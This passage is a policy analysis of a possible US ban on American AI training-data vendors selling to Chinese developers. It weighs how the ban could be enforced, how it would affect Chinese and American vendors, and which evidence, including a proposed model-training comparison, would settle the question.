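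A foreign vendor could also hire the same American lawyers and programmers who now work for Mercor. Since 2021 the United States has limited what Americans may do for Chinese military intelligence agencies, and IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026) reports that McCaul and other lawmakers want to extend those limits to civilian intelligence agencies. But freelancers who don't know the final customer can't be expected to obey a similar rule about work for Chinese AI developers. The United States would need Australia and other countries with capable vendors to adopt the sales ban too, and its own ban would have to cover American vendors' offices and subsidiaries abroad.

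### The effect on China's own vendors

A ban would give Chinese vendors more customers. Z Finance put China's core budget for advanced training data at about $150 million to $300 million a year, so moving even half of the reported $500 million to domestic suppliers would roughly double the market. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly already in talks to join a funding round of about $300 million for UniPat, one of these vendors. Another, Humanlaya, buys the internal records of failed companies to build training environments.

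Dagher thinks American vendors' accumulated know-how would be hard to reproduce. He cites a Z.ai co-founder who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered", and Lambert's impression in the spring that China had almost no data industry. But according to The Information, the American vendors have no lasting protection against competitors, and a new data company can reach sales of $10 million a year fairly quickly. A newcomer to advanced chipmaking, by contrast, needs years and machines it may not be able to buy.

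His better reply is that Chinese vendors would have to use their country's scarce computing power. American vendors now run AI models to generate tasks and grade attempts, so a Chinese developer that buys from them also benefits from American chips. A ban would remove that benefit even if Chinese experts were just as good. Chinese vendors are growing anyway, and Washington can't prevent that. A ban would speed up their growth but might delay Chinese developers in the meantime.

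### What American vendors would lose

Mercor could probably replace its Chinese sales, about $40 million a year by the higher estimate, with a few weeks of growth. Other vendors depend more on Chinese customers. If the Forbes figure is right, a ban would cost American vendors a total of $500 million in annual sales. If the other vendors pay their experts two thirds of revenue, as Mercor does, the experts would lose about $330 million a year, at least until they found other work.

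If Chinese developers could buy a substitute at 1.5 times the price, American vendors would therefore lose twice as much in sales as the developers would pay in extra costs. But demand from American developers is growing and could absorb many of the experts. Even so, low losses are a weak argument for a ban. If vendors would lose little because Chinese developers buy very little from them, the ban may also have little effect on those developers.

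### Facts that would decide the matter

On present evidence, the United States could enforce the ban against its own vendors at a tolerable cost, but the ban would probably only inconvenience the large Chinese developers. Three facts could change that judgement.

The first is what the $500 million buys. Congress or the Justice Department could demand the vendors' sales records and use them to separate spending on training environments and expert tasks from spending on simple labelling. If most of the money pays for labelling, the ban would achieve little.

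The second is how long Chinese and other foreign vendors would need to supply equally good tasks in fields such as law and finance, where software can't check the answers. An immediate ban could cause a serious delay if they need two years, but if they need only six months, they would probably catch up while the rule was being written.

The third is how much the American data improves a model compared with the alternatives. An independent laboratory could measure this by training three copies of the same Qwen model, one on American tasks, one on tasks from a Chinese vendor and one on free tasks, and testing them all on new professional work. Mercor's test used 1,928 tasks, and Mechanize estimates $2,400 of computing per task. With as many tasks per copy, the three training runs would cost about $14 million, less than 3% of what Chinese developers reportedly spend with American vendors in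 a year.
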